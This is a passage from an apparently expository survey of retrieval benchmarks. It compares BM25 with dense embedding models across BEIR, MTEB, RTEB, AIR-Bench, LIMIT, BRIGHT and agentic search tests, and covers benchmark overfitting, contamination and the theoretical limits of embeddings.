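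That assumption fails when the baseline is BM25 at its default settings. Kamalloo and colleagues ran three versions of BM25, using separate fields, one field or word pieces. Picking the version with the best test score for each dataset raises the average from 0.429 to 0.442. This gain of 0.013 is larger than the gain from 20 equal variants in the calculation above. Some of it would hold up on new queries, because titles are more useful in some collections than in others, but we can't tell how much from the test scores alone.

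The harm is far from certain in any one case. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* compared validation scores with scores on separate test data in several earlier studies. It counted a tuning run as overtuned if the search ended with settings that did worse on new data than ones it had already tried, and about 60 per cent of runs showed no overtuning. But those searches chose their settings on validation data, which left the test data free to check the result. A BEIR developer who tunes on test queries has no separate data left for that check.

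### Training on the benchmark's datasets

Seven of BEIR's 18 datasets have official training data, from 920 labelled pairs for SciFact to 170,000 for HotpotQA. Training on this data is allowed and makes a model better at those kinds of search, but its scores on those datasets are then in-domain results and no longer show how it handles unfamiliar data.

Training on a benchmark dataset's own labelled queries can raise scores more than picking lucky variants does. After such training on SciFact, Contriever scored 0.163 higher on that dataset than the MS MARCO version did in Kamalloo and colleagues' rerun. That difference alone would add 0.012 to a 14-dataset average.

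MTEB's maintainers measure this with a zero-shot score, which Chung and colleagues define as

$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of the benchmark's datasets that the model trained on and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark. Of the 15 retrieval datasets in the first English MTEB, seven have official training data, counting MS MARCO. A model trained on MS MARCO alone would score 0.93 on those 15, and one trained on all seven would score 0.53. Chung and colleagues plotted average performance against this score for the older English benchmark. They report that the highest-ranked models got there by training on benchmark tasks, and warn that models ranked lower might do better on unfamiliar data.

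This is the best-documented of the four practices because developers report their own training data. In January 2025, x-tabdeveloping proposed in *Zero shot* (2025) that users be able to hide models that had trained on the benchmark, which set off a debate among MTEB's contributors. The main difficulty was commercial models such as OpenAI's, whose training data is unknown. orionw wanted to remove them, arguing that listing them rewards companies for keeping their data secret. Kenneth Enevoldsen, a maintainer, feared that a strict filter would leave most leaderboards nearly empty and send users elsewhere. The team decided to show, by default, models that had not trained on the benchmark and models with unknown training data, with a warning sign beside the latter.

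The default filter hid models whose developers admitted training on one benchmark dataset, but showed models from companies that disclosed nothing. Users complained that this punished honesty, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more gradual display of the zero-shot score.

A developer of the retriever Arctic Embed, posting as lukemerrick, wrote that the top retrieval models on the leaderboard had disclosed training on nearly half of its datasets, so nobody could tell whether they were better or had overfitted. Lukemerrick also cited the Arctic Embed team's own tests, in which rival models that did well on MIRACL, a multilingual benchmark, were much less competitive on CLEF, an older and little-known collection that their developers had not trained on. This is evidence that some scores don't carry over to other collections, though it comes from a competitor. The drop could also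 be an ordinary loss on unfamiliar data, since MIRACL's documents are Wikipedia articles and CLEF's are newspaper articles.

The zero-shot score is a coarse measure, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. A dataset with 920 training pairs counts as much as one with 170,000. Related datasets count separately, so a model trained on FEVER still counts as zero-shot on Climate-FEVER, although both datasets use nearly the same Wikipedia articles. The score also depends on what developers choose to disclose.

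### Training data that resembles the benchmark

A developer can also generate training data that resembles the benchmark's instead of using the benchmark's own. An early example is GenQ, which trains on machine-written queries for each BEIR dataset. Thakur and colleagues presented it as a way to adapt a model to a new collection, which is sensible for a company with its own documents. On a benchmark, the same method would fit the model to the test collections.

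Language models make it easier to train on data that resembles a benchmark, and harder for others to detect. A developer who generates training data with one, as Microsoft did for E5-mistral, could ask for tasks like BEIR's, such as finding a counterargument or checking a scientific claim. Even without being asked, a language model may produce similar examples because it may have been trained on BEIR's public datasets. This may have raised some models' BEIR scores, but that is an inference from how the data is made. E5-mistral has a zero-shot score of 95 per cent on the newer English MTEB, which Chung and colleagues take as a sign that it generalises well to unseen tasks. However, the zero-shot score counts only the benchmark datasets that a developer lists as training data, so generated examples would not lower it however closely they matched the test.

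## 2024 to 2026: Tests on data that developers have not seen

When a benchmark's queries are unpublished, developers can't inflate their scores by testing many variants on them and picking the luckiest. If the data is also new to the model, it can't have gained an advantage by training on the benchmark. AIR-Bench and FreshStack, released in 2024 and 2025, used newly made queries. RTEB, launched in October 2025, kept some of its datasets private.

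### Comparing scores on two tests

A model that scores 0.60 on a public benchmark and 0.50 on a private one may have overfitted to the public one, or the private queries may just be harder. BM25's scores help to separate these explanations, because BM25 at its default settings can't have overfitted. If $P$ is a score on the public test and $H$ a score on the held-out test, the change in model $m$'s lead over BM25 is

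$$\Delta_m=(H_m-H_{\text{BM25}})-(P_m-P_{\text{BM25}})$$

Suppose a neural model scores 0.60 on a public test and 0.50 on a private one. If BM25 falls from 0.43 to 0.33, the model's lead stays at 0.17, so harder queries can explain the model's whole drop. If BM25 scores 0.42 on the private test instead, the lead shrinks to 0.08, and harder queries alone don't explain the drop.

Overfitting is only one possible cause when neural models do worse against BM25 on private data. Unlike the rebuilt ImageNet test, most held-out retrieval tests use a different kind of data from the public benchmark they are compared with. The private queries may share more words with their documents, which helps BM25, or come from a field that the model's training data barely covers. Changes in how neural models rank against each other are also informative, especially when two versions of one model differ only in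 their training data.

### AIR-Bench

*AIR-BENCH* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write queries for real documents. For each sampled document, the model describes a person who might need it and a situation in which they would, then writes a matching query. Generated queries can favour word matching, so the model rewrites each one several times to reduce the words it shares with the document. On *FormBench* (2026), a patent test with queries generated from the passages, BM25 beat every embedding model that had not been trained further.

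The language model then discards any query that its document doesn't answer. To find relevant documents without labels, an embedding model retrieves 1,000 documents for each remaining query, several rerankers vote on which are relevant, and the language model checks the winners. Version 24.05 has 69 datasets in 13 languages, from domains such as law, finance, healthcare and news.

To check the method, Chen and colleagues generated new queries for MS MARCO passages and compared how 17 retrievers ranked on these and on the original human queries. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82, or 0.69 without the quality checks. BM25 came last on both sets. The 16 neural models scored an average of 0.160 nDCG@10 higher than BM25 on the human queries and 0.181 higher on the generated ones, so the method doesn't by itself shrink the neural models' lead.

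On other domains, the lead did shrink. The table compares the 15 BEIR datasets in MTEB with AIR-Bench's seven English question-answering test sets.

| Model | BEIR, nDCG@10 | AIR-Bench, nDCG@10 | Lead over BM25, BEIR | Lead over BM25, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.408 | 0.392 | | |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.506 | 0.463 | 0.098 | 0.071 |
| GTE large v1.5 | 0.579 | 0.463 | 0.171 | 0.071 |
| bge-en-icl-e5data | 0.596 | 0.545 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
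| bge-en-icl | 0.617 | 0.536 | 0.209 | 0.144 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.627 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.142 |

BM25's score hardly changed, but all 14 embedding models in the comparison lost part of their lead over it, which fell from 0.170 to 0.105 on average. The labels probably don't explain the drop, because they came from an embedding model's results. Relevant documents that only BM25 would find therefore count as irrelevant, which should have widened the lead.

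Part of the drop may be because different people ran the tests. Chen and colleagues ran AIR-Bench themselves and copied the BEIR scores from the MTEB leaderboard, which largely relied on developers' own results. But NV-Embed-v2's shortfall on BEIR in the September 2026 rerun was only 0.027, compared with its drop of 0.077 here. The rest of the drop could come from overfitting, an ordinary loss on unfamiliar domains, or both.

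The bge-en-icl pair gives better evidence of overfitting. Both models have the same design, while bge-en-icl trained on more data from BEIR's datasets. It scored 0.021 higher than the other model on BEIR, but 0.009 lower on AIR-Bench's question-answering sets and 0.008 lower in Recall@10 on its long-document sets. The extra training thus raised the BEIR score without helping on new data, though the losses are small and Chen and colleagues report no significance test for them.

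Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* that the training data released with bge-en-icl includes examples from Quora, SCIDOCS and ArguAna, for which MTEB has only test or development data. They left these examples out of their own training to avoid contamination. They then trained models on different shares of a large mixed dataset. Models trained on all of it scored well on familiar tasks, but on out-of-domain tests, including RTEB, they could score lower than models trained on a fifth of it.

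Training on benchmark data can still improve a model's results on other data. Chen and colleagues trained mContriever, a multilingual version of Contriever, for 50 steps on FiQA, and its score on AIR-Bench's English finance set rose from 0.395 to 0.413.

### FreshStack

AIR-Bench's queries were new in 2024, but its documents came from existing collections. Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *FreshStack* to include recent documents too. It has 672 programming questions that people asked on Stack Overflow between January 2023 and June 2024, each with an accepted answer. The questions cover five topics, including LangChain (a toolkit for building language-model applications) and the game engine Godot 4. The documents are pieces of code and documentation from GitHub. The researchers give contamination, overfitting through repeated leaderboard use and outdated questions as reasons for building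 new benchmarks.

GPT-4o split each question and answer into about three "nuggets", or essential facts, and judged which documents supported each one. In a check of 60 of these judgements, an expert agreed fully with 71.7 per cent and rejected 16.6 per cent. The main measure, α-nDCG@10, gives a document less credit for a nugget that higher-ranked documents have already covered.

The researchers searched with the original question, with an answer that GPT-4o wrote from memory, and with the nuggets. These are averages of the published scores over the five topics:

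| Retriever | Question | GPT-4o's answer from memory | Nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.218 | 0.290 | 0.488 |
| E5-mistral | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.337 |
| BGE (Gemma-2) | 0.269 | 0.248 | 0.389 |
| Voyage-large-2 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.403 |
| All four combined | 0.343 | 0.326 | 0.541 |

With the plain question as the query, BM25 was last of the four single retrievers on three topics and third on two. The questions average 350 to 500 tokens and many contain code, so they include many words that have little to do with the solution. With the nuggets as the query, BM25 was the best single retriever on every topic. The nuggets contain the answer, which someone searching wouldn't have yet, so that result mostly shows that BM25 works well when the query uses the documents' vocabulary.

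An answer that GPT-4o writes from memory is a more realistic query, since a system can generate one for any question. BM25 scored 0.290 with these answers, level with the best dense model's score on the plain questions. All three dense models scored lower with the generated answers than with the questions.

In FreshStack, a reranker also narrowed the gap between BM25 and the dense models. Without it, BM25 trailed the best dense model by 0.071. When Voyage AI's rerank-2 reordered each system's first 100 results for the plain question, BM25 averaged 0.334 and the dense models averaged between 0.333 and 0.341.

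Data that is new to one model may not be new to a later one. In the same study, GPT-4.1 answered the questions better than GPT-4o when neither was given retrieved documents. The researchers suspect the reason was GPT-4.1's later training cutoff (June 2024, compared with October 2023 for GPT-4o). FreshStack can produce new datasets from later Stack Overflow questions, but the original is now one of RTEB's open datasets.

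### RTEB's open and private datasets

RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, includes private datasets that MTEB's maintainers hold and run models on. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) lists 20 open datasets and 13 private ones, mostly from law, finance, healthcare and code. For each private dataset, developers can see a description, summary statistics and a few examples. The maintainers promised to test models on the private data only through public channels and not to publish models trained on it.

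The RTEB announcement says that a large drop in a model's score from the open to the private datasets would suggest overfitting, and that some models already show such a drop. But the two groups of datasets differ in several ways, including language. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, compared with four of the 20 open ones, counting the multilingual MIRACL. A reader noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets and multilingual models better, and asked whether language was the cause. A reply pointed to RTEB's English subset, which avoids much of this problem.

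Keeping a test set private protects against tuning on its scores, but models may still have trained on the data it was built from. One closed finance set combines FiQA with Stanford's Alpaca data and about 1,300 pairs that GPT-3.5 generated. Many models are trained on FiQA, so their training data probably includes some of this material. Another closed set comes from TAT-QA, a public question-answering dataset, and a third from CoNaLa, a public collection of programming questions.

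Word matching may have an advantage on RTEB. Hugging Face says that about half the datasets come from question answering (14 of the 33 are marked this way in the dataset list), where a question and its source text often share many words. The labels for a closed set of German court decisions came partly from BM25 similarity, which Hugging Face acknowledges as a slight risk. Other closed sets, such as those of Japanese laws and French tax cases, use a document's title as the query. The closed code set, however, removes function names and arguments from the documents to make matching harder.

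The announcement gives no score for BM25. Tateno notes that RTEB, like MTEB, evaluates embedding models, and that comparing them with lexical or other retrievers is not its main purpose. Anyone can run BM25 on the open datasets, but only holders of the private ones can calculate $\Delta_m$ for RTEB. Without BM25's scores, a drop or a rise on the private part is difficult to interpret.

### Four static models on RTEB

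The blogger stephantul published scores for four static models, which give each word piece a fixed vector regardless of the surrounding text. The two "potion" models were distilled from a larger model's embeddings, and the other two were trained directly on large collections of sentences. Kenneth Enevoldsen, an MTEB maintainer, ran all four on RTEB. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Training | RTEB subset | Public | Private |
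|---|---|---|---|---|
| potion-multilingual-128m | distillation | multilingual | 23.23 | 36.63 |
| static-similarity-mrl-multilingual-v1 | supervised | multilingual | 24.54 | 43.73 |
| potion-base-8m | distillation | English | 24.11 | 37.45 |
| static-retrieval-mrl-en-v1 | supervised | English | 29.09 | 44.48 |

All four models scored 13 to 19 points higher on the private part, so that part was probably easier for models of this kind. Queries made from titles and summaries may have raised the scores, since even a simple model can match their words. A model could therefore overfit the public datasets and still score higher on the private ones.

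The two multilingual models are more informative. Their public scores were 1.3 points apart, and they were almost equal on MTEB's multilingual tasks (47.23 and 47.24), but the supervised model led by 7.1 points on the private part. stephantul had expected the distilled models to do better on new data. The private test doesn't show what caused the gap. The supervised model may generalise better, or its training data may be more similar to the private datasets.

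Octen, which makes embedding models, announced that its 8B model ranked first on RTEB on 12 January 2026, with 0.795 on the public datasets and 0.816 on the private ones, and presented this as evidence that it had not overfitted. The static models also scored higher on the private datasets, which weakens that argument. Their rises of 13 to 19 points don't show how much a strong model's score would normally change, because a strong model starts much closer to the maximum score of 1. Comparing Octen's model with strong models that have different training histories would be more useful.

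### The removal of the private column

In early 2026, MTEB's maintainers removed the "Private" column from RTEB's main table. The same code change removed the private datasets from the overall score and based the ranking on the public datasets. The code refers to two discussions, issues 3902 and 3934, but includes no reason for the removal. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page describes the removal as temporary and links to an announcement. The notice was still there on 30 November 2026, so the column had not returned.

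The change makes claims of first place harder to compare. Octen's claim in January used a ranking that included the private datasets. When Nvidia advertised its Nemotron-3-Embed-8B as first on RTEB in July 2026, with a score of 78.5, the main table no longer counted those datasets. Developers can download the datasets behind the later ranking, so they can tune models on them, as they can with BEIR.

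### Who holds the private data

Someone has to hold the private test data, and the people with the most expertise often work for companies that sell or publish embedding models. Frank Liu, listed first of six authors on the launch announcement, belongs to the Hugging Face organisations of both RTEB and Voyage AI, which sells embedding models that compete on such benchmarks. In August 2025, before the launch, Liu's account also merged q275343119's *fix:Vendor column style & closed dataset*, a change to the original RTEB leaderboard that affected its closed datasets.

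This means that users have to rely on the maintainers' promise, but it isn't evidence that Voyage AI trained on the private data or that Liu broke the promise. The promise rules out publishing models trained on the private datasets, but someone who knows what they contain could still choose similar public training data. The promise also covers only maintainers. The software package *mteb 2.27.22* (Enevoldsen, Tazi and Reimers, 2026) lists Enevoldsen, Roman Solomatin and Isaac Chung as its maintainers, who all co-wrote the announcement. The announcement doesn't name the people who can see the data.

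AIR-Bench has a similar conflict of interest, because its developers include researchers from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Jina AI, which both have models in the comparison. The Beijing academy's bge-en-icl models came first and second on the English question-answering sets, while Jina's model ranked 13th of 15, one place lower than on BEIR. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieval models they used for quality control may have biased the test. They published the procedure, so others can check for that bias more easily than they could with private data.

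To test a commercial model that runs only on its owner's servers, the maintainers must send the company the private queries and documents. The company then has the texts, but not the relevance labels. An agreement can forbid it from keeping or using the texts, but the maintainers can't tell from the scores whether it complied.

TREC's blind tests avoid part of the problem because NIST, which runs them, doesn't sell retrievers. They cost more than a leaderboard and give results only for participating systems. The most relevant private test for a company choosing a search system is one on its own documents. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models*, RTEB co-author Tom Aarsen calls testing on your own task the "be-all-end-all", but notes that not everyone has the data ready.

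A test on unseen data can be fairly small if BM25 and the neural model are run on the same queries. Suppose the per-query difference between their nDCG@10 scores has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 144 queries, the standard error of the average difference is 0.025, so a true lead of 0.05 would be two standard errors. With 50 queries, RTEB's stated minimum per dataset, the standard error is 0.042, and a lead of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

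## 2024 to 2026: Newer tests on which BM25 wins or stays close

Since 2024, researchers have published several tests on which BM25 beats strong dense models or comes close to them, for different reasons. In some tests, the queries share exact words with the right documents, which favors lexical methods. Others require retrieving so many different combinations of documents that a model with one vector per document may not be able to return them all. In others, an AI agent writes the search queries and can include the words BM25 needs. Some tests are also too small for a small difference in scores to mean much.

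### LIMIT and the size of an embedding

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, and the vectors of four documents have equal length and point north, east, south and west. The dot product then ranks the documents by how close their directions are to the query's. A query that points north-east returns the north and east documents first. No query can return north and south as its top two, because east or west is always closer than one of them. Changing the directions of the vectors doesn't help, since the top two are always neighbours on the circle, and only four of the six possible pairs are neighbours. With a third dimension, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and then each of the six pairs is the top two for some query.

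Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this limit. Take $n$ documents whose vectors have length one and $d$ dimensions. Suppose that for every set of $k$ documents there is a query vector, also of length one, that scores each document in the set at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. Then

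$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with a document $i$ that is only in $S$ and a document $j$ that is only in $T$. The query for $S$ must score $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and the query for $T$ must do the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives

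$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

where $u$ stands for query vectors and $v$ for document vectors. The difference between two vectors of length one is at most 2 long, so $u_S$ and $u_T$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Now draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every query vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$, whose volume is $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ times that of a small ball. No more than that many small balls can fit.

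At $\gamma=0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of real models, the bound is 12 dimensions for every pair of documents out of a million, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Commonly used embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two people are right answers. The right answers all come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles. Scores are out of 100.

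| Retriever | Type | Recall@2, 50,000 profiles | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles | Recall@2, 46 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | lexical | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | late interaction | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | dense | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | dense | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | dense | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-mistral | dense | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
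| Qwen3-Embedding | dense | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |

Of the six dense models that Weller and colleagues compared, Qwen3-Embedding had the highest BEIR average but the second-lowest Recall@100 on LIMIT. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 profiles at once.

### Why the dense models failed

The theorem alone does not explain these scores. At $\gamma=0.1$ it requires only three dimensions to retrieve every pair from 46 documents and nine to retrieve every pair from 50,000, while the models in the table have thousands. Weller and colleagues also optimised query and document vectors directly on the right answers, without any text, adding documents until the optimisation failed. Twelve dimensions were enough for 46 documents. A curve fitted to results for up to 45 dimensions puts the limit for 4,096 dimensions at about 250 million documents,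 although that is a long extrapolation.

Later theoretical work suggests that dimension is less of a barrier than the title of the LIMIT paper implies. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed for a nearly optimal margin grows in proportion to $k\ln n$. Going from a million documents to a billion therefore raises that number by only half. The paper also finds that the sigmoid loss separates the sets in far fewer dimensions than the contrastive loss that Weller and colleagues used, so their free-vector experiment probably overstates how many are necessary.

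If the margin can be arbitrarily small, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, so five are enough for LIMIT. But for 50,000 documents, this construction guarantees a margin of only about $10^{-20}$, which is smaller than the rounding error in computing a dot product.

Weller and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because the data was unfamiliar. They trained a dense model, ModernBERT-embed-large, on about 2,000 similar examples with different likes, and its Recall@10 rose from near zero to 2.8 at best. When they trained the same model on the test queries, it reached 99.8, so it could memorize the answers but did not learn a rule that worked for new queries.

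Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the problem to the encoder that turns queries into vectors. They kept the document vectors fixed, gave an optimiser the relevant documents for each query, and had it search for a query vector that would rank them first. The resulting vectors reached at least 95 per cent recall on nearly all of 20 datasets from LIMIT, BEIR and BRIGHT (a test of reasoning, described below). The main exception was TREC-COVID, which has hundreds of relevant documents per query. The results show that suitable query vectors exist, but not that an encoder could work them out from the words of a query.

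They then trained models on 70 per cent of LIMIT's queries and tested them on the rest. Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned every training query, but its recall on the test queries was 0.068, even though all 46 relevant profiles had appeared in training. GTE-ModernColBERT's recall was 0.998. Wikum and colleagues suggest that late interaction generalises because it compares query words with document words directly. A late-interaction model that has learned to look for "sports cars" can do the same for "scuba diving", whereas a dense model has to encode each new item correctly in a vector that already represents dozens of others.

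They also constructed a task that a small query encoder can solve perfectly, but any learner that sees only averages over its training data needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance. The task is artificial, and an algorithm that can examine individual examples solves it quickly. The result shows that such an obstacle to learning is possible, but not that it explains the results on LIMIT.

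### Is LIMIT only a word-matching test?

LIMIT's queries suit BM25 because each one names an item in the same words as the relevant profiles. Weller and colleagues also used BM25's worst failures to find and remove overlapping items from the list. *Latent Terms* (2026) describes the benchmark as trivial for lexical models. BM25 has a separate vector position for every word, so it avoids both the limit on dimensions and the need to learn where each item belongs.

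Weller and colleagues tested this objection by replacing the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent and Qwen3-Embedding's by 38.9 per cent, leaving BM25 below most of the dense models. BM25's win on LIMIT therefore depends on exact word matches. The dense models' failure is still informative, because a person could answer the original queries by reading the profiles, and people search lists of products, parts or staff for one attribute among many.

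Ordinary benchmarks rarely test this. For each query, Weller and colleagues added up how much its relevant documents overlap with those of every other query. The average total was 28.5 on LIMIT, 0.4 on SciFact and zero on Natural Questions. Scores on LIMIT and BEIR showed no obvious correlation, so a developer who looks only at BEIR would miss the weakness.

Later models have narrowed the gap through late interaction. In *SPARSEUP* (2026), the late-interaction model LateOn had a Recall@2 of 74.2 on LIMIT, while the other models in the table scored between 0.8 and 28.2. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some families of queries and documents, a single vector must be exponentially large to rank the relevant documents first, while a set of vectors can stay small. On their ANDOR benchmark, training improved dense models only marginally but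 multi-vector models substantially.

### BRIGHT and queries that need reasoning

BRIGHT, released in 2024, tests retrievers on queries that may share few words with the right documents. According to *QReason* (2026), it contains 1,384 real queries from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. In one task, the query is a programming puzzle and the system must find other puzzles that share a sub-problem with it.

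BM25 does badly on BRIGHT, with an average nDCG@10 of 14.5 out of 100 across its 12 subjects, but general-purpose dense models are not always much better. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on four of the subjects, where BM25 averages 18.7, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 20.6 and GTE-Qwen2-7B 24.5. BM25 beats the OpenAI model on earth science and robotics.

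Developers then trained retrievers specifically for reasoning. For ReasonIR, for example, they generated synthetic training data that calls for it. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists these published results for BRIGHT's original queries:

| Retriever | Average nDCG@10 | Subjects (of 12) where it beat BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 | |
| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 | 12 |
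| RaDeR | 25.5 | 11 |
| DIVER | 28.9 | 12 |

*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports BRIGHT scores of 37.1 for a later dense retriever with 4 billion parameters and 63.4 for INF-X-Retriever, which rewrites the query before searching. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports 26.3 for INF-Retriever-Pro, which appears to be from the same family. If the two systems share a retriever, most of the difference between their scores came from the rewriting. BM25 stayed close on BRIGHT only until developers trained for queries that require reasoning.

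Killingback and Zamani, who built a newer benchmark called CRUMB, point out that BRIGHT's Stack Exchange subjects have only 500 to 2,000 full documents each, and that many of the passages taken from those documents are leftover web page text such as menus.

*Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (Killingback and Zamani, 2025) introduced CRUMB, which covers eight tasks whose queries combine several requirements. In one, the query is a patient's history and the system must find suitable clinical trials. In another, the query describes the plot of a half-remembered film. In a third, the query describes a set of things, such as German spy comedies or mystery films from the 2000s.

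The best neural model averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.346 and found 58.7 per cent of the relevant documents in its first 100 results. The models did worst when query and document shared few words or when shared words did not reliably indicate relevance. Sets were the hardest task, because a page can match most of a query's words and still fail one of its conditions. BM25 has the same weakness, since it scores a page higher for containing "comedy" whether the query asks for comedies or excludes them. Rewriting the queries with a language model helped the weaker models but made the strongest one worse on every measure.

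### Agents that write their own queries

An AI agent can search many times, read the results and change its query, so it may not need a retriever that handles long questions well. BrowseComp-Plus tests this on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, with 830 questions that each combine several clues. Most questions have one to four key documents.

When *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) used each full question as a single query, BM25 found only 4.7 per cent of the evidence documents in its first 100 results, against 47.7 per cent for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Their nDCG@10 scores were 1.6 and 20.3 out of 100. A full question contains many words about clues and conditions, and the evidence documents may use few of them.

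That gap was much smaller when agents did the searching. In *AgentIR* (2026), agents running on different language models made 31 to 42 BM25 searches per question and found 43 to 47 per cent of the relevant documents. They answered 33 to 36 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 50 per cent when the same agents used the dense model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a difference of 14 to 17 points.

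BM25's settings may also have lowered its scores. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), values of $k_1$ and $b$ suited to long documents raised an agent's accuracy by 71 per cent relative to its earlier score. When the agent searched short passages, it answered 57.2 per cent of the questions with BM25, more than the *AgentIR* agents did with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The two studies used different language models and different units of text, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, BM25 scores from an agent test mean little unless the settings suit the documents.

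### Agents that search the files directly

Li and colleagues removed the retriever. Their agents searched the collection with ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which finds every line containing a given string, and then opened the files that looked useful. This is lexical retrieval without BM25's ranking, since the agent decides which matches matter.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 69.0 per cent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B to 80.0 per cent, and cut the cost of the whole test from $1,440 to $1,016. On 100 of the questions, they also compared the tools with a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 nano:

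| What the agent could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 32% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45% |
| grep and reading files | 61% |
| all command-line tools | 73% |

The agents with full command-line access found 28 per cent of the key documents on average, against 57 per cent for the agents with the dense retriever. The command-line agents still did better because they made better use of the documents they found. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the command-line agent answered 176 questions that the retrieval agent did not, although the retrieval agent had found at least one key document for 142 of them. The experiment therefore tests how an agent reads as much as how it searches.

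The method also does worse on larger collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated web pages, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and tool calls per question rose from 39 to 87. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5 per cent. A grep search returns every match in no useful order, so each added document can make the first clue harder to find. BM25 and dense retrievers are designed to avoid this problem by ranking documents by relevance.

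The same study includes a ranking test on six datasets from BRIGHT and BEIR, and its BM25 baseline looks too low. BM25 scores 15.8 out of 100 on SciFact, compared with 66.5 in the original BEIR results, and 31.5 on ArguAna, compared with 41.4 in Kamalloo and colleagues' results. Using those two higher scores would raise BM25's average from 20.3 to 30.4 and cut the lead of OpenAI's embedding model, which averages 33.1, from 12.8 points to 2.7.

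### Code search

Programmers have found that coding agents do well with grep, even though benchmarks show dense models far ahead of BM25. *Embeddings vs. Grep*, the November 2026 study that included the two bug reports shown earlier, examined this conflict. Its main set has 1,265 queries from ten Python projects. Each query describes a code change, and the relevant documents are the source files edited to make it.

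The dense model led BM25 overall, but by how much depended on the evaluation. On curated bug reports, it led by 0.121 in nDCG@10 when both systems searched 1,000-character chunks. Letting BM25 search whole files cut the lead to 0.034. Counting edited test files as relevant raised it again to 0.165, because the dense model ranked a test file first on 59 per cent of these queries and BM25 on 34 per cent. (The researchers chose BM25's whole-file setting on the evaluation queries, which may make the dense model's remaining lead look slightly too small.)

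A language model then read each query and listed identifiers that the code might contain, such as function names and error terms. BM25 searched with both the query and these identifiers.

| Queries | Dense | BM25, whole files | BM25 with added identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated bug reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Code changes from 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Code changes from 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
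| Code changes from 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

With the added identifiers, BM25 scored higher than the dense model on all four sets, although only its lead on the curated reports was statistically significant. Adding the same words to the dense model's queries raised its scores by only 0.03 to 0.07. BM25 with added identifiers also led by 0.094 on changes that programmers submitted after the language model's release, so the language model was not simply drawing on memorized changes, although its training data may have included these public projects.

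BM25 with the plain query beat the dense model on 24 per cent of the curated reports and 21 per cent of the 2026 changes. Choosing the better retriever for every query would have added about 0.09 to the dense model's score, but the classifiers and two language models the researchers tried were little or no better than guessing at this choice, scoring between 0.47 and 0.54 where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also built about 30 systems to choose between BM25, the dense model and a hybrid of the two. On 539 new queries, the best of these gained 0.005 over always using the hybrid, a difference well within chance, while perfect choices would have gained 0.077.

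The failure is understandable, because the words a query shares with the right file are unknown until someone has found that file. On average, the results do fit the rare-word explanation from the early BEIR work. The dense model led whole-file BM25 by 0.125 on queries whose rarest shared word was common, but trailed it by 0.046 on queries that shared a very rare word.

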